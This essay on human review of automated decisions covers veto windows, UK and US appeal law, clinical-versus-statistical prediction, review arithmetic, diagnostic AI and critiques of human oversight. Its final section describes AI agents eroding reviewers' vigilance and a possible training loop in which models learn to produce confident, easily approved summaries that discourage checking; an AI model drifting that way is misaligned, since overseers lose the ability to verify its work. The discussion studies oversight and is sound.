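If a reviewer doesn't answer and both acting and not acting could do serious harm, the right default is to pass the case to someone else. A hospital system that flags a possible overdose for a patient in intensive care can't safely give the drug or withhold it, so an unanswered alert should go to the doctor on call. This allows more time for a decision but takes up another person's attention. The last person in the chain may not answer either, so the designer still has to decide what happens then.

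### Noel Sharkey's objection

The best-known objection to veto windows comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey ranks five levels of control. At the fourth, a program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. Sharkey, who chairs a group of experts campaigning for limits on such weapons, calls this level unacceptable.

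Part of Sharkey's argument is that people who have to decide quickly rely on automatic thinking, so they settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous scene without noticing the ambiguity. A man firing a rifle looks like a fighter, although a glance around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. People thinking this way also favour whatever the computer has suggested. Sharkey cites the 2003 Iraq war as an example of the errors that a demand for fast vetoes can cause. American Patriot batteries destroyed one British and one American aircraft in that war, killing three airmen.

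A veto design also undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. An operator who is unsure, distracted or out of time has in effect agreed to it.

Sharkey also rejects the level at which a program selects the target and a person must approve it. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who worked this way were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. He prefers that a person deliberate about the target from the start, but might accept a list of options if there is enough time to weigh them. His psychological argument counts against rushed approval as much as against a rushed veto. The two differ only in what happens when an operator falls behind, since actions the operator hasn't reviewed go ahead under a veto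 but not under a hard gate.

Defenders of soft gates can reply that the veto window for civilian decisions need not be short. A lender can hold a payment overnight. Sending only doubtful cases to a reviewer also allows more time for each one, and fifteen minutes on a doubtful loan leaves more room for second thoughts than ninety seconds on every loan. The arithmetic supports Sharkey's position on killing, because no later override recovers any of the loss, so a defender of soft gates for loans can still oppose them for air strikes.

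This reply is weak if firms set short windows anyway to save money, or if events limit the time for review, as an incoming missile does. A partial safeguard is to record whether anyone opened the file. The lender can then count unopened cases as unreviewed instead of approved, and lengthen the window or change the default if there are many.

### Appeals in UK law

An override after the fact has an advantage over a veto because the person affected can start it. The applicant knows about her hospital stay and has good reason to mention it. But appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because people don't appeal against loans they shouldn't have received.

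The UK has built its general rules on this kind of override. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they don't apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

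Article 22A sets the test of meaningful human involvement described in the previous section, and Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. If a language model weighed the applicant's letter about her illness, the lender would be using health data. It could then automate the decision only if she gave explicit consent, or if the decision met a test of substantial public interest and was either necessary for a contract or had a basis in law. Considering her letter might therefore make an automated decision fairer to her, but it would also make the decision harder to automate lawfully.

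For significant decisions that an organisation is allowed to automate, Article 22C requires it to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to add to these safeguards. Ministers can also declare that a particular kind of check does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could loosen the test without a new Act.

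The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) details how people should be able to challenge automated decisions. A refused borrower might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. When the lender gives her the result, it should also tell her how to challenge it. The reviewer should see the original data and any new evidence she supplies. Spot checks don't meet this requirement, because she has to be able to start the review herself. If reviewers regularly change decisions on appeal, the organisation may need to fix a fault in its system.

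The organisation must respond within one month, and can take two more if the request is complex. That is almost no remedy for someone who needs the money by Friday. In the earlier arithmetic, r shrinks with every week the appeal takes, so a lender that wants to defend its soft gate as reversible would have to answer much faster than the law requires.

Routing also complicates compliance, because the 300 applicants whose files an officer properly reviews fall outside Article 22C, while the other 2,700 are entitled to its safeguards. Where similar decisions affect some people seriously and others hardly at all, the ICO advises organisations to protect everyone unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart.

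### Human review in American states

The state laws of this kind already in force in the United States are weaker. Since 31 July 2025, Minnesota's statute on *Consumer Personal Data Rights* has let people question the result when a company profiles them for a significant decision. They can also learn the reason for the result and, if feasible, what they could have done to change it. If the data was inaccurate, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated. The statute doesn't mention a human reviewer, so the company could apparently correct the file and run the model again. That would help the applicant with the namesake's bankruptcy but not the one who was in hospital, because the record of her missed payments is accurate. Connecticut also gives people a right to question such decisions, according to MS Law Group, and Nixon Peabody (2026) dates the latest amendments to Connecticut's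 law to 1 July 2026.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that rights involving a human reviewer take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company has thirty days after an adverse decision to explain the part its system played. If the person affected asks, the company must offer "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

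Colorado's right is broader than the British one in that it applies whenever the system materially influenced the decision, so a borrower can ask for a review even if an officer signed the refusal. But the company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender with thousands of refusals a month may argue that reviewing them isn't reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the attorney general would have to decide whether to contest that argument.

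The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October and said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that this statement is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by xAI could also delay the start.

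California requires businesses to let people opt out of automated systems for significant decisions, unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. A lender can therefore automate the initial decision on every application if it has people review appeals.

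### Who appeals

An appeal process helps only people who know about it and use it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) finds that people often don't know when an organisation has automated a decision, what data it used or how it reached the result. It cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, but having concerns doesn't mean they know where to complain.

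Organisations sometimes don't know that their software is making decisions. The ICO spoke to more than thirty employers about their recruitment software, and Inside Privacy reports that many described it as support for human decisions. But the ICO's evidence suggested that the software was often deciding without meaningful human involvement. An employer that doesn't realise it is automating rejections is unlikely to tell candidates how to contest them.

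There seem to be no published figures yet on how many people have used the new UK right. Those figures would matter because appeals can correct only the refusals that people challenge. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appealed, and reviewers corrected 60% of those cases, appeals would correct 6% of wrong refusals. Even a flawless reviewer would correct only 10%. The people who don't appeal may also be those with the least time, money or confidence in writing letters.

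British law has a way around this for the police and other law enforcement bodies. They may withhold the usual safeguards where, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision themselves as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A lender could likewise reopen some of its refusals without waiting for a complaint, choosing them at random to find applicants the model rejected with high confidence but wrongly. Its officers would then have less time for the doubtful files.

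## The case for acting without human sign-off

When the lender's officers reviewed the decisions its model was most confident about, they corrected 48 errors but replaced 114 sound decisions with worse ones. People who favour autonomy without sign-off build their case on results like this. They see a review step as an intervention in its own right and want evidence that it helps before anyone adds it. Supporters of hard gates usually put the burden of proof on the system instead.

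Some eye-screening software already works without human sign-off. The argument for allowing this is about results, so evidence can refute it for any particular use. It is much less persuasive to someone who thinks a loan applicant is owed a human decision even if humans are wrong more often.

### Meehl and the parole tables

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 prisoners released on parole. A sociologist named Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the crime, age and any earlier offences, pointed to success. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting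 who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about twenty such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts in his head, and in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines them. After a later correction to one study, the formula did at least as well as the expert in every comparison.

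In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. They counted a difference only if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, about as well in 64 and worse in 8. The experts usually had all the formula's information and more, and experience made little or no difference to their accuracy. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so we can't use them to identify which decisions need a human.

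Even a crude formula can predict better than an expert. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas giving every factor equal weight beat expert intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. One likely reason is that formulas avoid the inconsistency of experts, who often judge the same facts differently at different times.

Benjamin Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules beat human judgment almost by definition under the conditions Meehl set: a small number of possible outcomes, facts in machine-readable form, and scoring by average accuracy. Suppose a lender knows how often each type of applicant repaid. The rule "predict whatever happened most often for this type" then makes the fewest mistakes possible from those facts. A loan officer can beat it only by knowing something that isn't in the data.

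Meehl accepted that people sometimes have good reason to override a formula. His example was a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who hears that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The loan applicant's hospital stay is the same kind of exception. But experts see such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula, their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones.

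Most of these studies compared an expert alone with a formula alone, but a review gate combines the two. Professionals have long objected that they use both. Grove and Meehl reply that someone still has to turn the facts about a person into one prediction. If the expert agrees with the formula, the review changes nothing. If he disagrees, only one of the two predictions can be used, so the value of the review depends on how often he is right when he disagrees.

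### When review lowers the error rate

Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong. A reviewer with catch rate c and wrong-override rate w leaves errors in e(1 − c) of all decisions and adds new ones in (1 − e)w, so the error rate after review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

This is lower than e only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of sound decisions can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how often the system is wrong. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 cases contain 50 errors. The reviewer fixes 20 of them but spoils an average of 28.5 of the 950 sound decisions, so the error rate rises to 5.85%. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer fixes 80 of 200 errors and spoils 24 of 800 sound decisions, so the error rate falls to 14.4%.

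| System's error rate | Error rate after this review | Catch rate needed, as a multiple of the wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.57% | More than 99 |
| 5% | 5.85% | More than 19 |
| 7% | 6.99% | More than 13.3 |
| 20% | 14.4% | More than 4 |

This reviewer's catch rate is about 13.3 times his wrong-override rate, so his correct and wrong overrides cancel out when the system is wrong about 7% of the time. If a lender hired him to check a model with a 20% error rate and then switched to one with a 5% error rate, his overrides would start making its decisions worse, even if he were as skilled as before.

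Instead of removing the reviewer, the lender could let him override the model only when he can point to a document that contradicts it. If that cut his catch rate to 25% and his wrong-override rate to 0.5%, the error rate after review would be about 4.2%, which is better than the model's 5%. Anyone who wants to abolish a review step because of this arithmetic should first check whether a stricter override rule would bring the error rate below the model's own.

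### What the two mistakes cost

Counting errors treats a lost customer and an unpaid loan as equally bad. To correct for this, let L be the cost of the mistake the reviewer fixes and M the cost of the one he makes when he spoils a sound decision. With h for his time and d for the delay, as before, review is worth having when:

e × c × L − (1 − e) × w × M > h + d

Suppose, as before, that a bad loan costs the lender $5,000, turning away a good borrower costs it $500, and a review costs $15. The model is wrong in 5% of its approvals and 5% of its refusals. The officer catches 40% of the model's errors and reverses 3% of its correct decisions. When he reviews an approval, he saves the lender an average of $100 by stopping bad loans and loses it $14.25 by stopping good ones. After the cost of the review, the lender gains about $71, before accounting for the delay, even though the officer introduces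 more errors than he corrects. When he reviews a refusal, he saves the lender an average of $10 by approving good borrowers and loses it $142.50 by approving bad ones.

Counting only its own costs, the lender would therefore have him check approvals and let refusals stand. But if a wrongly refused applicant loses $10,000, perhaps because she can't pay the deposit on a flat, and that loss is counted too, he should check refusals and let approvals stand. Reviewing an approval would then lose about $199 on average, while reviewing a refusal would save $67.50, before his fee. California's law on medical insurers likewise requires human review only for refusals. The formula can't settle whose losses to include, and in this example that choice determines which decisions he should review.

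### People with AI against the better of the two alone

The arithmetic shows that review can do harm. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured how often adding a person made results worse in practice. They searched more than 5,000 papers for experiments that had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together on the same task, and found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons.

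The meta-analysis combined results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Combinations did worse on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they gained 0.19 on average, though that gain could have been chance.

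In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. This fits the arithmetic, since skilled people should have a higher catch rate and a lower wrong-override rate.

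In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to a hard gate. But many participants were crowdworkers or students doing unfamiliar tasks, and the AI systems are now several generations old.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the gap to 0.20.

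The loss has therefore persisted despite a change of technology, although results still vary widely between experiments. Comparing the combination of people and AI with whichever scored higher alone also slightly underrates the combination, because when the two are about equally good, luck partly decides which scores higher in a given experiment.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled a different part of the job. For example, the officer could establish whether the applicant was in hospital, and the model could then estimate her chance of repaying. He would contribute a fact that only he can find out, without giving a second opinion on the model's estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the analysis doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

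Both analyses also weaken the case for keeping AI out altogether. A hospital whose doctors now diagnose alone would probably gain from adding AI whose diagnoses the doctors must approve. Sign-off looks worse only when the alternative is letting a better system act by itself.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a recent example of a system that does better alone. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex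 Case Benchmark* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The doctor or the AI reads a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests in writing before naming a disease. A separate AI model answers from the case file and makes up a plausible result for any test the real patient never had. MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles, including one that argues against the leading diagnosis and one that looks for cheaper tests.

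In that earlier version, 21 generalists worked without any references and scored about 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test did not let them use textbooks, colleagues and other resources that doctors normally use. The 2026 study partly addresses this objection by giving physicians references, which raised their score from 22% to 36% and closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The physicians still worked alone, though, and in a hospital a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist.

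Simulated cases can show that a system asks better questions and draws better conclusions when the answers are clear and complete, but not how it copes with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom, or whether anyone gets better treatment. Nearly all of the journal's cases also involve an unusual disease. Most coughs a family doctor sees are colds, and a system that is good at diagnosing rare diseases might order a lot of needless scans. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice.

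The study compared the AI with doctors but didn't test doctors reviewing the AI. The AI was wrong on 20% of the emergency cases, the same error rate at which review helped in the second worked case. A doctor who caught 40% of those errors could spoil up to 10% of the correct diagnoses before review did net harm. So the result is strong evidence for using the AI but much weaker evidence for removing the doctor's approval. A doctor who finds the right diagnosis 47% of the time alone may be poor at telling when the AI is wrong, as people were with the hotel reviews, but checking a proposed diagnosis is often easier than coming up with one.

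Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that an older model, OpenAI's o1, also did better than physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary still advises using such models for second opinions until prospective trials have been done. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will use MAI-DxO and physicians will independently assess the same patients. That would test the system outside a simulation, but to learn what sign-off adds, researchers would also have to show some of the physicians its diagnoses and count the changes they make.

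### Decisions that cannot wait

For some decisions the loss from delay, d, is so large that the reviewer's skill hardly matters. When a shopper taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software compares the payment with the customer's habits and known patterns of fraud, then accepts or declines it, usually within a couple of seconds. Honest customers would give up and leave if an analyst took five minutes over each payment, and thieves would already have the goods if the bank approved every payment and checked afterwards.

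Banks put people at other points in the process. Analysts study confirmed frauds and adjust the software. Many banks also text the customer to ask whether she made a suspicious payment, and if she says yes, they let it through on a second attempt. This lets the person who knows the answer override the software, at almost no cost to the bank.

An implanted defibrillator has even less time to act. It gives a shock within seconds of detecting a deadly heart rhythm, and it sometimes gives one when the heart is only beating fast. Doctors can't approve each shock, but they can read the device's records and change its settings. Moss and colleagues reported in 2012, from a trial with 1,500 patients, that setting the devices to wait longer or to treat only faster rhythms cut the risk of a first needless treatment by more than three quarters.

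Companies can easily exaggerate how urgent a decision is. A fair test is whether a pause would defeat the decision's purpose. Someone standing at a till can't wait until tomorrow for a card payment to be approved, but a borrower can still use a loan approved tomorrow. Customers may well prefer an instant answer, but that preference should be counted in d as an ordinary drawback of waiting, which a serious enough mistake can outweigh.

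### Rare catastrophes

One objection is that high average accuracy can hide rare, disastrous errors. Suppose a hospital's drug-dosing software makes a minor mistake in one dose in 100, at an average cost of $300, and a fatal one in one dose in 10,000, which the hospital counts as a $10 million loss. Averaged over all doses, the minor mistakes cost $3 per dose and the fatal ones cost $1,000. The software is about 99% accurate, but the fatal mistakes account for nearly all the harm it does.

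The rule with costs can handle this if somebody knows how often the fatal error happens, but rare errors are hard to measure. If a system has handled n cases without a catastrophe, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fatal errors occur less than once in 10,000 doses, the hospital would need about 30,000 doses without one. At 20 doses a day, that would take about four years, and the hospital could have to start again after a major software update.

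Supporters of autonomy can answer that a reviewer helps only if he catches the error, which he may never have seen before. A fixed limit on the dose that software can order may protect patients better, because it works the same way at any hour. But a limit prevents only the errors that somebody foresaw. A pharmacist might also notice an absurd order that no rule covers, such as an adult's dose for a newborn whose weight a nurse entered in the wrong units.

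The objection seems right about decisions where the system's record is short and one mistake would be ruinous and permanent. It is weaker for an $8,000 loan, because the lender can't lose much more than $8,000. Meehl's evidence doesn't count against the objection, because those studies scored predictions by average accuracy, and a patient may reasonably care more about the worst case.

### One fault in every case

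People's mistakes are scattered, while a faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every case. Suppose the lender has a hundred officers who decide 3,000 applications a day without a model, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. They make about 150 mistakes a day, and between about 125 and 175 on 19 days out of 20. Suppose a model is wrong only 2% of the time, except that on one day in 100 a fault in its data makes half its decisions wrong. Its average error rate is about 2.5%, half that of the officers, but on the bad day it makes 1,500 mistakes.

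The damage depends on how long the fault lasts:

wrong decisions = cases per day × share wrong × days until someone stops it

If nobody noticed for two weeks, the model would make 21,000 wrong decisions. A fault that large should show up within hours, because the approval rate would jump or collapse. Smaller faults are more dangerous. If the model misreads the income of people who are paid weekly, and they are 1% of applicants, it may make 30 wrong decisions a day without visibly changing any total.

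This is a good argument for having someone read files, but not for having someone approve them all. An officer who read 30 random files a day would come across one of the weekly-paid applicants about every three days. Once he understood the fault, the lender could correct the model and rerun every affected application. It couldn't do that for mistakes scattered among the decisions of a hundred officers, because it wouldn't know which files to check.

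Having an officer approve every file wouldn't necessarily prevent repeated errors either. If his screen shows the same misread income figure, he will miss the error every time the model makes it. To catch it, he needs separate information, such as the payslip. Officers with the same training and prejudices can also make the same mistake on thousands of files.

The problem gets worse when many lenders buy the same model. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse one good applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and the same data, all three will refuse one in ten. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this "algorithmic monoculture" can make firms' decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate choice for each firm.

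Human review has a benefit here that the lender leaves out of its own calculation. If each of the three lenders had an officer who independently caught 40% of the wrong refusals, the share of good applicants whom all three refused would fall from 10% to about 2%. No lender has much reason to pay for an officer to achieve this, because applicants get most of the benefit. If the lenders instead used models with independent errors, the share would fall to 0.1% without any officers, but models trained on the same credit records are unlikely to differ that much.

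## The case against relying on individual reviewers

An officer at each of the three lenders would protect applicants only if he consistently caught 40% of the wrong refusals. Critics of individual review doubt that anyone can count on this. Hard gates, soft gates and appeals all depend on somebody opening a file, noticing what is wrong with it and acting. These critics think institutions usually set up the job so badly that nobody could do it well. They would require an institution to justify using the software before it does so.

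Critics of individual review may think that the system is bad too, and that the reviewer's presence allows the institution to keep using it. They don't necessarily want fewer people involved, unlike supporters of autonomy without sign-off, who would remove the reviewer because they think the system does better alone.

### Ben Green's two objections

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some stress that officials are free to depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively.

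Green's first objection is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and telling them to be careful doesn't prevent either mistake. Their working conditions make oversight harder. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he points out that overseers have many cases and tight schedules.

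His second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges keep using such scores, partly because judges can disregard them, but required written warnings about the scores' limits. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a later experiment in which such warnings had limited effects. If judges can't correct for a bad score in practice, their freedom to disregard it is a poor reason to show it to them.

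Green gives a similar example from Austria, where the public employment service developed a model that predicted job seekers' chances of finding work and lowered women's scores. The agency told critics that its counsellors had the final say. This would be a good answer if counsellors often corrected the scores, but the agency could give it without knowing whether they did.

The reviewer can also take the blame for a system's mistake. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. His criticism had some merit, but it drew attention away from the department's decision to use software that could misidentify suspects.

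### Evidence before adoption

Green would replace these policies with two-stage oversight of the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Suppose a benefits office wants to use software that flags likely fraud. It would have to show that its records can predict fraud well enough to justify accusing people. If it planned to rely on caseworkers to dismiss false accusations, it would also have to test the caseworkers, perhaps by giving them 500 old cases that the software had flagged and whose outcomes the office knew. If they dismissed only 30% of the false accusations, the office couldn't tell the public that caseworkers would protect people who were wrongly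 flagged. It would have to improve the software or the review, or do without the software.

If there is no evidence that review helps, supporters of autonomy would let the software decide alone, while Green would bar the agency from using it. His rule is stricter than a hard gate in one respect, because the agency could not justify the system just by hiring someone to approve each decision.

The proposal fits public agencies best. A private lender has no voters to consult, so the nearest equivalent would be a regulator that approves credit models before lenders use them.

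### Bainbridge's ironies

Green's first objection has a history in engineering. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on factories and aircraft, explains why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then watches the machine all day and takes over when something goes wrong.

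An operator who mostly watches an automated system loses skill because he no longer uses it. An experienced operator changes the output of a chemical plant with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. He also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and he needs more skill than usual. Researchers have since reported a similar loss of skill among doctors who work with AI.

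Attention fades much faster. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the machine. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has no better standard to check them against. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

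The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, shows how these problems combine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two younger pilots had flown mostly Airbus planes, which pilots spend more time monitoring than flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever he lowered the nose, which was the right action.

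The same irony applies to a loan officer's practice at finding errors, even though he reads files rather than watching a dial and can usually take longer than four minutes. If he reads 30 files a day and the model gets 10% of them wrong, he sees about three mistakes a day. If the lender switches to a model that is wrong 1% of the time, he sees one about every three days. Applicants are better off, but the officer has fewer chances to learn what a mistake looks like and more reason to expect that the next file is fine.

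### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a person's approval is meant to make someone responsible for the decision, but that person can end up blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and of the company behind it.

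In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had assigned a safety driver to watch the car and take over in an emergency. Its software failed to identify the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while the software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

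The safety driver had a duty to watch the road and wasn't doing so. But Uber had switched off a safeguard that didn't depend on her attention and had given her a job that people do badly when they have to do it for long periods.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers and lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technician couldn't see the fault and because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. A loan officer is easier to blame, because the payslip was in the file and his name is on the approval. A lender that gave him ninety seconds to read the file can still say he should have noticed. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways such arrangements fail, finds that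 the causes are often outside the person's control and asks lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" the reviewer.

### Nine jobs for one reviewer

Crootof and colleagues trace many of these failures to lawmakers adding a person without deciding what the person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that people handle unusual circumstances well and software handles them badly, so they require a person and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

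They list nine roles that a rule might give this person. The examples here apply the list to the loan officer.

| Role | What the person is there to do | The loan officer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | Notices that the model counted a bonus as salary |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Halts payments when approvals suddenly jump |
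| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept | Explains why the lender refused |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | Reads the applicant's letter |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Signs the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has acted, or represent human values | Lets the lender tell a regulator that a person is involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Makes the payment wait |
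| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Stays employed |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Helps an applicant who can't use the website |

One officer may have several of these roles, and they can conflict. The previous section considered a rule that let him override the model only when a document contradicts it. That rule would make him better at correcting errors, but it would also stop him from helping the applicant who had been in hospital, because no document contradicts her payment record.

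The role also determines how to judge the officer's usefulness. His catch rate measures how well he performs the corrective role, but it is almost no guide to how well he performs the dignitary one. If a lender found that he caught few of the model's errors, it might still want him to explain refusals, but it would have no reason to make every approval wait for him. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to name the role and then regulate the person, the software and the organisation together, as they say regulators of railways and nuclear reactors have done. They don't argue for or against automating any particular decision.

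### How AI agents wear down their reviewers

AI agents make the reviewer's job even harder. The loan officer checks one recommendation, while someone using an agent may have to check a long stream of plans, file changes and messages between programs, usually while trying to get their own work done with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the design of current agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

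An accountant might use an AI agent to reconcile her company's books each month. At first she can tell when an entry looks wrong, because she used to do the work herself. After a year of approving the agent's entries, she has lost some of that ability, and a new colleague who has only approved entries never develops it. Meanwhile, the agent takes on longer tasks, so each approval covers more steps.

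Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on user signals, including approval. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers treat this approval as a sign of good work, training will favour such summaries, which make it even easier to approve without checking. This mechanism is plausible, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and it doesn't show the whole loop operating in a product.

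Unlike Green, its authors would put their effort into supporting the reviewer. They group their proposals under six headings:

- Friction at important moments, such as asking what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.
- Fewer and better-chosen approvals. The agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, after software has checked whatever doesn't need judgment.
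- Monitoring of the reviewer. If she spends less and less time on each case while her approval rate stays the same, she may have stopped reading. Planted errors, which they call "canaries", test this directly.
- Training, including regular practice at the task without AI.
- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Job design, so that the reviewer has the right expertise, doesn't gain from approving, and has no volume targets that punish careful reading.

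Breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the reviewer noticing her own decline. The monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to judge her performance. Once she knows the company tracks reading time, she can also leave each file open longer without reading it.

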